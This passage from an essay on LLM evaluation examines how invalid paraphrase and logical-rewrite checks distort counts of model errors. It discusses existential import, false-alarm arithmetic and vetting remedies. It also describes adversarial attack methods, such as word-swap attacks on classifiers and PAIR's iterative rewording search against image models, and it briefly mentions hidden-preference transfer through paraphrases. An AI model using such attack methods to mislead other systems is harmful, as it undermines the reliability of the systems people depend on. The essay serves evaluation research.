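In the first family, the premises are that rain means wet ground and that it is raining, and the question is whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive version replaces the first premise with the equivalent "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". The passive version changes the question to "Is the ground made wet?", which is slightly different because being made wet requires a cause. The premises imply that the ground is wet but not that anything made it wet, so a very literal reader could answer "Cannot be determined". But the models' answers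 to passive versions nearly always matched their answers to the base versions.

The negative questions are more ambiguous. The correct answer to "Is the ground not wet?" is supposed to be "No", meaning that the ground is wet. But many English speakers would also say "No" to mean "No, it isn't." "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" can also sound like a request to confirm that the ground is dry. When a model must answer in one word, the tester cannot tell a logical error from a different reading of the question.

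The original question in the second family is whether cats are mammals. Its "contrapositive" is "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?" The correct answer to both is "Yes", so the check is sound, but the second question is a form of double negation, not a contrapositive, because it asks whether a denial is wrong. The actual contrapositive is that anything that is not a mammal is not a cat.

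The label matters because Gu and Chen want to identify which logical operations cause failures. The cats example comes from a category of 50 families on nested negation. If all 50 have a "contrapositive" like this one, they make up about a sixth of the 290 contrapositives in the benchmark. GPT-5.4-mini's answers disagreed on 80 of the 290. Its failure rate on real contrapositives could then be from 12.5% to 33%, depending on how many of the 50 are among those 80.

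In the third family, the premises are that all dogs are mammals and that a certain animal is a mammal. The base question asks whether the animal is necessarily a dog, and the negation flip asks whether we can rule out that it is a dog. The answer key correctly gives "No" for both. But a model that answered "No" to the first and "Yes" to the second would not contradict itself, since if we can rule out that an animal is a dog, it is not necessarily a dog. We need the key to tell that the second answer is wrong, so this pair is an ordinary graded question and not a consistency check.

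### The 119 undetermined answers

High effort helped GPT-5.4 in three of the seven categories. On nested negation, for example, the share of families with five correct answers rose from 50% to 94%. But on the 50 families about quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some"), that share fell from 92% to 20%. The model gained 36 families in the three categories and lost 36 on quantifiers, so its overall score stayed at 86.6%.

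All 119 of the model's errors on quantifiers were answers of "Cannot be determined". Gu and Chen report the number of such answers for four of the five versions, and the number for the fifth, contrapositives, follows from the total.

| Version of the question | "Cannot be determined", out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Base question | 24 |
| Contraposition | 5 |
| Double negation | 38 |
| Negation flip | 26 |
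| Quantifier rewriting | 26 |

Gu and Chen interpret this as excessive caution. They suggest that, with more reasoning, GPT-5.4 often treats "valid universal/existential inferences" as undetermined. But whether those inferences are valid may depend on a question logicians have disagreed about.

### Does "all" imply "some"?

In traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, "All unicorns are hairy" implies "Some unicorns are hairy", because a general statement is assumed to imply that the things it describes exist. This assumption is called existential import. In modern logic, "All A are B" means only that if something is an A, it is also a B. This is true when there are no A, so it does not imply that some A are B.

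Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether "all A are B" implies that there are any A. Someone who hears that all of Anna's children live abroad will assume that she has children. But a sign saying that all trespassers will be prosecuted can be true even if nobody trespasses. *Some Reflections on the Set-based and the Conditional-based Interpretations of Statements* (2014) points out that people do not always assume existence, and proposes stating the assumption where an argument needs it.

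A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, such as "All A are B" and "All B are C". Its validity can depend on existential import, the assumption that "All A are B" implies that at least one A exists. Of the 24 forms of syllogism that are valid in traditional logic, nine are invalid in modern logic, which doesn't make this assumption. Zong and Lin (2024) found in *Categorical Syllogisms Revisited* that nearly all earlier datasets implicitly rely on existential import, and urge researchers to state the assumption.

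Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, tested whether models follow modern or traditional logic. GPT-5 accepted exactly the 15 forms that are valid in modern logic, so it scored 100% by the modern standard but 62.5% (15 out of 24) by the traditional one. Training models to reason at length tended to push them toward modern logic. On English syllogisms about things that exist, the modern score of Qwen3-8B rose from 70% to 98% in its reasoning version, while its traditional score fell from 85% to 65%. The prompts asked the models to consider whether any terms were empty, which probably drew attention to the issue.

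A similar shift would explain why GPT-5.4 did worse on quantifiers when it reasoned more. If the answer key assumes existential import and the model does not, some of its 119 answers were correct by the modern standard.

The same kind of mismatch appears in *Immediate Inference* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models judge one statement on the assumption that another is true. OpenAI's o3 scored between 23% and 38% on four of the twelve kinds of inference, and at least 98.8% on the other eight. Those four are the only ones that require existential import. In one example from the paper, the premise is that all "wrong bishops" are bishops (in chess, a wrong bishop is one that cannot control the square where a pawn would promote). A model answered that it was undetermined whether some wrong bishops are bishops, which the answer key counted as an error. Jiang and colleagues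 attribute o3's low scores to unstable logical standards, but "undetermined" is the correct answer in modern logic for these four kinds of inference.

Their instructions do mention "classical categorical logic", which a model could take to mean the traditional rules. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro evidently took it that way, because it scored 100% on all four. In Zang and colleagues' test, the same model mostly followed modern logic in English. The convention a model follows can therefore depend on the prompt, and CRTBench's prompt does not specify one.

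An answer key can also apply a convention inconsistently. Jiang and colleagues accept the step from "All A are B" to "Some B are A", which requires existential import. Yet in their key, "No fish are mammals" has no valid contrapositive. Under their rules, that statement implies "All fish are non-mammals", then "Some non-mammals are fish", and finally "Some non-mammals are not non-fish", which is a weaker form of contrapositive. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10% on questions of this kind. If it gave the weaker form, its answers were valid under the convention used in the rest of the key.

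### How much a disputed key could explain

CRTBench may have this problem, but that is only a hypothesis, because Gu and Chen print none of the 50 quantifier families. The results of o4-mini count against it. The model failed only 11 families in the whole benchmark, so it matched the answer key on at least 39 of the quantifier families. If the key often relied on existential import, o4-mini's answers must have relied on it too.

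GPT-5.4's answers are harder to explain. If the rewrites are valid, either all five questions in a family have definite answers or none do. GPT-5.4 gave five definite answers in ten families, and those families passed. It could have answered "Cannot be determined" to all five questions in at most five families, since it gave that answer to only five contrapositives. Even changing the answer key to match the model wherever possible would therefore raise its score from 10 families to at most 15, or 30%. In the other 35 or more, the model's answers contradicted each other.

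This conclusion depends on the rewrites being equivalent, which the cats example makes uncertain. Suppose the premise is that all guests are vegetarians, and the base question is whether at least one guest is a vegetarian. In modern logic, the answer is undetermined. If the "contrapositive" is whether someone who is not a vegetarian could be a guest, the answer is "No" under either convention. A model could then correctly answer "Cannot be determined" to the first question and "No" to the second. Such questions would explain why GPT-5.4 gave so few undetermined answers to contrapositives, but not why it gave more to double negations than to base questions.

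"Some" could cause similar trouble. In everyday speech, "Some guests have arrived" suggests that others have not, but in logic it can still be true when all of them have arrived.

Gu and Chen promise to release the questions and the models' answers once their paper is accepted, but neither appears to be public as of December 2026. With the data, a logician could mark each of the 250 quantifier questions under both conventions and check whether the rewrites are equivalent. A tester could also add a sentence such as "There is at least one guest" to every version and run the model again. If GPT-5.4 still answered "Cannot be determined", existential import would not explain that answer.

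### Rewriting the formula first

In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make logical rewrites more reliable by applying the rules to formulas instead of English sentences. They started with problems that existing datasets provide both in English and as formulas. A program changed the formula using one of 20 types of rule, and a language model translated the result into English. The test checked a model's answers to the original and rewritten problems against each other instead of against an answer key, so a dispute over existential import would not affect the count of violations as long as the two versions remained equivalent.

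Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gave different answers in 21% to 29% of 3,091 pairs. Changes to the premises as a group, such as reordering them, caused the fewest violations (16%). The violation rate was about twice as high when the program added something trivial to the conclusion, as in "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one."

The translation back into English can still go wrong. Zhou and colleagues drew a random sample of 360 violations and had GPT-5.4 look for rewrites that had changed the meaning. People inspected the 54 it flagged and found four bad translations. The audit also found one misread answer, for a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. This is far below the 38% that Cho and colleagues found for language tasks, but nobody checked the 306 violations that GPT-5.4 had not flagged. If one in 20 of those also had a bad translation,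 the real rate would be about 6%. Automatic rewrites of logical wording can be much worse: *FormInv*, a test of mathematical reasoning, found that 47% of its automatically generated variations in connectives had changed the meaning.

Some rewrites are equivalent to the original only if the model uses no background knowledge. Two of Zhou and colleagues' rules replace words with abstract symbols, one for names and the other for properties and relations. Together they led to violations in 33% of pairs. Suppose the premise is that Rex is a dog and the question is whether Rex is an animal. Most people would say yes, but if the premise is that Rex has property P and the question is whether he has property Q, nobody can tell. Under strict entailment, the answer is "Unknown" both times, because the premise does not include the fact that dogs are animals. A violation on such a pair shows that the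 model used background knowledge, which is an error only if it was instructed not to.

Comparing answers without a key also misses consistent errors. Zhou and colleagues checked the answers against the datasets' keys and found that both answers in a pair agreed but were wrong in 14% to 22% of pairs, depending on the model.

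## How invalid checks distort the count of model errors

A test set with a few invalid checks can work well for a weak model and be nearly useless for a strong one. Suppose a tester runs a paraphrase check on 10,000 pairs of questions, and in 5% of the pairs the two questions differ in meaning. If the check reports a violation on half of these 500 invalid pairs, the tester gets 250 reports that aren't evidence of a contradiction. The fewer real contradictions the model produces on the other 9,500 pairs, the more these reports distort the results.

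Let u be the share of invalid tuples, a the rate at which invalid tuples trigger a report, and v the violation rate on valid tuples. The share of reported violations that are false alarms is

ua / (ua + (1 − u)v).

The table applies the formula to four models of increasing quality. The values u = 5% and a = 50% are illustrative.

| Violation rate on valid pairs (v) | Real violations | False alarms | Reported failure rate | Share of reports that are false |
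|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,900 | 250 | 21.5% | 12% |
| 5% | 475 | 250 | 7.3% | 34% |
| 1% | 95 | 250 | 3.5% | 72% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 250 | 2.6% | 96% |

As models improve, v falls, but u stays the same because it is a property of the test set. False alarms therefore make up a growing share of the reports. In this example, the reported failure rate cannot drop below 2.5%, and every violation reported for a perfect model would be a false alarm. For false alarms to stay under 10% of reports when v = 1%, the test set could contain only about 22 invalid pairs in 10,000.

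Invalid pairs also make improvements look smaller. A model that contradicts itself on 2% of valid pairs would have 440 reported failures, and one that does so on 1% would have 345. The second model makes half as many real errors, but its reported failures are only 22% lower.

The rate a can change too. A weak model may overlook the difference between "deaths" and "casualties" and give the same forecast for both, while a careful model gives two different forecasts and fails the check. If a rises from 50% to 80% as v falls to 1%, the share of false alarms is 81%, compared with the 72% it would be if a stayed at 50%.

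The formula slightly overcounts false alarms because it treats every report on an invalid tuple as one, even though the model may also have gotten one of the questions wrong. Such cases become rare as models improve, so the formula is most accurate for the strongest models.

It also shows why a high rate of human approval may not be enough. People agreed with the filters of Faghih and colleagues on 92.4% of 380 pairs of grade-school math problems from GSM8K. If the other 7.6% were invalid and half of them triggered a report, 17% of the reports would be false for a model with v = 20%, and 80% for a model with v = 1%. With only 380 pairs in the sample, the true share of invalid pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 10%.

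### The same effect in ordinary benchmarks

A flawed question in a benchmark with an answer key is much like an invalid check, because a model that answers sensibly can fail it. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined samples from 15 benchmarks that the leading models of the time had nearly mastered. They read every question that at least one model got wrong. For most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' failures came from bad questions or wrong keys. On four benchmarks, including GSM8K, the percentage of flawed questions was higher than the error rate reported for leading models. One GSM8K problem starts with ten stalls of cows but then distributes new cows among "the twenty stalls".

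Real model errors remained among the flawed questions. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

Programming tests have had similar trouble. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that people had already reviewed for flaws. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 tasks are 16% of the whole set, without counting any flaws in the tasks that o3 solved consistently. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks in a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, are also broken.

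### How errors add up within a tuple

Many paraphrase checks use several rewordings of each question, and each added rewording raises the chance that at least one is invalid. If 3% of paraphrases are invalid, independently of each other, the share of sets with at least one invalid paraphrase is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, where n is the number of paraphrases in each set. That is about 9% for sets of three, 14% for sets of five and 26% for sets of ten. The shares are lower if the invalid paraphrases cluster on a few confusing questions.

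The effect of an invalid check on the error count depends on how the tester scores the set of questions. Suppose a model answers 20% to a question about 100 deaths and to two good paraphrases, but 45% to a third version about 100 casualties. All four forecasts could be reasonable, because casualties include injured people.

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest forecast minus lowest | 25 points |
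| Average gap over all six pairs of forecasts | 12.5 points |
| Original forecast compared with the median of the three rewordings | 0 points |

The gap between the highest and lowest forecast is the measure most distorted by bad paraphrases, because a single one can determine it even when the other three forecasts agree. A strong model's real inconsistencies are often small, while a change in meaning can justify a large difference, so a tester who sorts the sets by their largest gap may find mostly bad paraphrases at the top. In chess, taking the largest difference over seven rotations and reflections did not have this problem because all seven were valid.

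Taking the median or majority answer can keep one bad paraphrase from affecting the result, but it also hides a real error on one good paraphrase. If the third version had been a faithful rewording, the 25-point gap would have been a real inconsistency of the kind the tester was looking for.

Testing more paraphrases per question does not necessarily raise the share of false alarms, because real errors add up as well. Suppose 3% of paraphrases are invalid, half of those trigger a report, and the model contradicts itself on 1% of the valid ones. With one paraphrase per question, about 2.5% of questions fail. With five, about 12% fail, but invalid paraphrases cause roughly 60% of the reported contradictions in both cases. An inconsistency rate of 12% sounds much worse than one of 2.5%, even though neither the model nor the quality of the paraphrases has changed.

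### Why searching for failures finds bad rewordings

Testers often search for rewordings that make a model fail, since random ones rarely do. But changing the question's meaning is one of the easiest ways to change a model's answer, so the search favors invalid rewordings.

Suppose again that 3% of rewordings are invalid and half of those change the model's answer, but the model is so good that only 0.1% of valid rewordings change it. A single random rewording then changes the answer 1.6% of the time. A search that tries 100 independent rewordings of each question finds a change for about 80% of the questions. If all the rewordings were valid, it would find one for only about 10%. The search keeps only the rewordings that change the answer and reports them as the model's weaknesses, but about 94% of them are invalid.

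Invalid checks could not distort the error count in the genetic search for chess failures, because its rotations were always valid. The targeted rewording of court facts was not guaranteed to produce valid checks.

### What people found in adversarial texts

Researchers know this kind of selection best from adversarial text attacks, which are programs that alter a text until a classifier changes its label, for example from "negative review" to "positive review". The attack is supposed to preserve the text's meaning, so a changed label counts as the classifier's error. Most of the studies below tested programs that swap individual words, a cruder method than paraphrasing with a modern model.

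Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two such programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. They drew 100 successful attacks for each combination of program and dataset and asked ten people per attack how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both well below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4. One attack changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

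The researchers then made TextFooler accept only much closer synonyms and check the grammar of its rewrites. The average ratings rose to about 4, and the success rate on three sets of reviews fell from 85–93% to 5–14%. The stricter settings probably blocked some valid rewrites too, so the fall does not measure exactly how many of the original attacks were invalid. But it shows that a classifier's apparent weakness can depend strongly on how close in meaning the tester requires a rewrite to be.

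TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because TextFooler accepted looser synonyms. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same restrictions, GeneticAttack's method succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6%).

Changing a text's meaning does not always change its correct label, so other researchers asked people to classify the altered texts. For *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) collected five ratings for each of 5,581 successful attacks. The raters' label matched the original in 81% of attacks on detectors of abusive language but in only about half of those on sentiment classifiers. In one attack, a program changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", and the classifier correctly called the new sentence positive. The figures for sentiment may be somewhat too low, because the researchers counted a label as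 changed if the typical rating was neutral.

People also disagree with the labels of texts that nobody has altered. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) therefore included unaltered texts in its survey of 378 people, which covered nine attack programs and more than 3,000 texts. Participants disagreed with the original label for 28% of the altered texts and 11% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points. People gave the expected label to 55% of the texts from the two worst programs and 88% of those from the best, about the same as for unaltered texts. The number of words changed had no measurable effect on whether people gave the expected label, so limiting the number of changes would not have been a good way to filter out invalid texts.

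Automatic similarity scores can be high even when most of the altered texts have changed in meaning. In the 2024 CheckThat! competition, teams altered texts to mislead classifiers that detect propaganda, rumors and other misinformation. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) reports automatic similarity scores between 0.68 and 0.86 for the team's own entry, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. When people scored the examples manually, they found that only 11% had preserved the meaning.

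The team then examined some of the individual changes. About half introduced false information, such as turning a professional athlete into a "professional maid". Another quarter were negations, such as changing "Grease did not have a soundtrack" to "Grease did include a soundtrack". Only about 15% fully preserved the meaning.

Much of the gap arises because the automatic measure scored each sentence separately and took the mean, and the texts had about six sentences on average. If five sentences are unchanged and score 1, and the sixth states the opposite of the original and scores 0.3, the text still gets 0.88. The competition also rewarded attacks that altered few characters. Reversing a claim often takes only a few, so some attacks that did this received high scores.

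### Riddles that a model judge accepted

Language models can now write fluent paraphrases and judge them, but selection remains a problem. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) searched for rewordings that confuse models that mark the object described by a query in a picture. In PAIR, one of the methods tested, a language model proposes a rewording, gets feedback on how well the image model did, and tries again for ten rounds.

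PAIR's rewordings often read like riddles. It replaced "the sauce" with a description of a component that was neither the main ingredient nor the garnish and was spread over the plate "in a somewhat fluid form", which could also describe oil or dressing. It replaced "the youngest person" with the individual who would be closest to the beginning if everyone lined up in order of birth, which literally means the oldest person. Model judges accepted both rewordings.

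The researchers labeled 310 pairs of original and reworded queries themselves. Their published rates imply that 111 were valid. With a simple prompt, a judge based on the model Qwen3-32B accepted 223 pairs, 107 valid and 116 invalid. A better prompt, a similarity threshold, and a check of capitals and punctuation together reduced this to 140 pairs, 46 of them invalid.

These figures do not measure how often the judge errs on ordinary paraphrases. The researchers deliberately chose many difficult pairs, including 60 in which the rewording was more than twice as long as the original. They also counted a pair as invalid if a capital letter or the final punctuation had changed, although such changes rarely affect the meaning.

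Another problem is that, for each query, the evaluation discards the rewordings the judge rejects and then picks the remaining one that hurts the image model's performance most. If the judge has wrongly accepted a riddle, the evaluation will probably pick it, because a riddle is likely to do more damage than a valid paraphrase. The best combined attack succeeded on up to 68% of queries, but nobody reread the selected rewordings to check how many were valid. A filter that makes few mistakes on random paraphrases can make many on the ones selected this way, so testers need to measure its accuracy on those.

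### What the remedies cost and miss

The table compares five remedies, using the earlier example of 10,000 pairs with 95 real violations and 250 false alarms.

| Remedy | Work required | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| People vet every pair | 10,000 readings | Changes in meaning that the vetters overlook |
| People vet every violation | 345 readings | Errors on invalid pairs that passed |
| People vet a random sample of violations | 100 readings, for example | The same errors, and which of the unread violations are real |
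| An independent model vets every pair | 10,000 model calls and a human check of the judge | Changes in meaning that both the writer and the judge overlook |
| A program builds the pairs by formal rule | A rule that someone has proved | Errors that appear only with freely worded questions |

Having people vet every pair is the only remedy for freely written paraphrases that can remove every kind of invalid pair, whether the model passed or failed it, but it is slow. For *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark of altered texts, five annotators judged each example that reached them, and at least four had to agree. The whole selection process discarded between 86% and 96% of the candidates on three of the tasks. Even then, people gave the expected answer to only 85% to 89% of the surviving examples. Asthana and colleagues point out that the benchmark has about 5,000 verified examples, compared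 with 1.5 million unverified ones in their own collection.

Fluri and colleagues suggest vetting only the violations when checks are looser. In the example, this reduces the vetting work by 97% and, if the vetters make no mistakes, removes the 250 false alarms. Dividing the 95 remaining violations by 10,000 gives a failure rate of 0.95%, close to the true rate of 1%.

The vetters never see the 250 invalid pairs that passed. Some are harmless because the change in meaning doesn't affect the correct answer. In others, the model should have given two different answers but gave the same one. Suppose the correct answers differ in 400 of the 500 invalid pairs, and the model gave different answers in 250 of those. It made an error in each of the other 150, more than the 95 errors that vetting confirmed. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their search for bad benchmark questions.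 They inspected only questions that some model got wrong, so their count of bad questions is a lower bound.

**Vetting a random sample.** Suppose the tester draws 100 of the 345 violations at random and finds that 72 are false and 28 are real. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.28 × 0.72 / 100) × √((345 − 100) / (345 − 1)) = 0.074.

The last factor corrects for the sample including a large part of all the violations. Between about 21% and 35% of the violations are real, or 71 to 122 of them, so the failure rate is 0.7% to 1.2% rather than the reported 3.5%. The method saves more work in larger tests, because the same 100 readings would give a margin of about 9 percentage points even if there were 34,500 violations.

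Every violation has to have the same chance of being included in the sample. The 62% from the LLMorph audit came from a sample that did not meet this condition. Even if a sample of 100 violations contains no false alarms, their true share among all violations could plausibly be as high as 3%.

Sampling from all the pairs instead of the violations gives a much less precise failure rate. A tester could estimate u that way and subtract the expected false alarms from the reported rate r:

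v = (r − ua) / (1 − u).

If 50 of 1,000 random pairs are invalid, u is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. Even if the tester knew that a was exactly 50%, v could be from 0.3% to 1.7%. Reading 100 violations gives a narrower range than reading 1,000 random pairs. Reading a random sample of the pairs that passed is still useful, because it is the only low-effort way to find errors that invalid pairs have hidden.

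A second judge helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two judges misses 20% of the invalid pairs. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 20 of the 500 invalid pairs, and about 10% of the reports are false. If they miss the same pairs, both miss 100, and about a third of the reports are false.

*You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* (2026), a study of how training on paraphrases can pass on a model's hidden preferences, includes a check of this kind. GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase, and GPT-5-mini then rescored them all. The researchers used the share of accepted paraphrases that GPT-5-mini rejected to estimate how many bad ones had got through. For texts that contradicted the preference, they told GPT-5-mini to look specifically for reversed or weakened statements. But both models come from OpenAI and may overlook the same things, so their agreement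 can make the paraphrases seem better than they are.

In SPARTA, Qwen3-32B judged rewordings that it had partly written itself. A Llama-based judge given the same simple prompt wrongly accepted fewer pairs. Of the pairs it accepted, 63% were valid, compared with 48% for Qwen. But it rejected 36% of the valid pairs, while Qwen rejected 4%.

The judge should also be independent of the model under test. A model that wrongly treats two equivalent questions as different will tend to answer them differently. If it is also the judge, it will tend to reject the pair as invalid, which would remove some of its own real errors from the test.

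Agreement with people can be a misleading measure of a judge's quality. In *Brittlebench*, human annotators and a model judge agreed 94% of the time on whether a rewording had kept the meaning. But if 94% of the rewordings in a sample are good, a judge that accepts everything reaches the same figure without catching any bad ones. On a five-point scale of paraphrase quality, GPT-4o's ratings correlated only moderately with people's (rank correlation 0.447). The researchers also mixed deliberately flawed paraphrases into the annotators' work. Giving a model judge the same test would show directly how many bad paraphrases it misses.

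When a program applies a formal rule, such as rotating a chess board or combining ranges of stock returns, u is zero as long as the rule and the program are correct. The false-alarm share is then also zero, however good the model becomes. But the test is narrower, because no formal rule can produce all the ways people might word a question.

### When vetters disagree or cannot follow the question

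Every remedy that relies on human judgment depends on people being able to tell whether two texts mean the same thing. In Morris and colleagues' survey, an average of only about five of the ten raters chose the most common of the five answers. For the stricter attacks, the average rose only to 5.6. Some of this disagreement was between neighboring answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree", but the rest shows that it isn't obvious whether some rewrites keep the original meaning.

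The wording of the vetters' question also matters. Morris and colleagues warn that people who rate how "similar" two sentences are tend to give high scores when most of the words match, even if the meaning has changed. They recommend asking instead whether the changes preserve the meaning. They also suggest including some easy cases with known answers to identify careless raters.

A tester can report the remaining disagreement as a range. If reviewers agree that 80 of the 345 violations are real and 230 are false but remain split on 35, the model has between 80 and 115 real violations. Discarding the 35 disputed cases would give a single number but remove many of the subtle wordings that a strong model is most likely to get wrong.

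Adding reviewers does not help if none of them understands the question. For a paraphrase of a research problem in an unfamiliar field, they might all agree that two terms are interchangeable when a specialist would know that they are not. If no specialist is available, the reviewers cannot tell whether a violation reflects the model's error or the model's response to a distinction they missed.

Some checks would still work because they don't require anyone to judge whether a reworded passage has kept its meaning. A person who doesn't understand a prediction can confirm that one prompt asks for the probability that the quoted statement is true and another for the probability that it is false. If the statement has one definite meaning, the two answers must add up to 100%. A tester can also ask the same question twice in identical words. However, neither check tests whether the model would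 understand the passage in other words.
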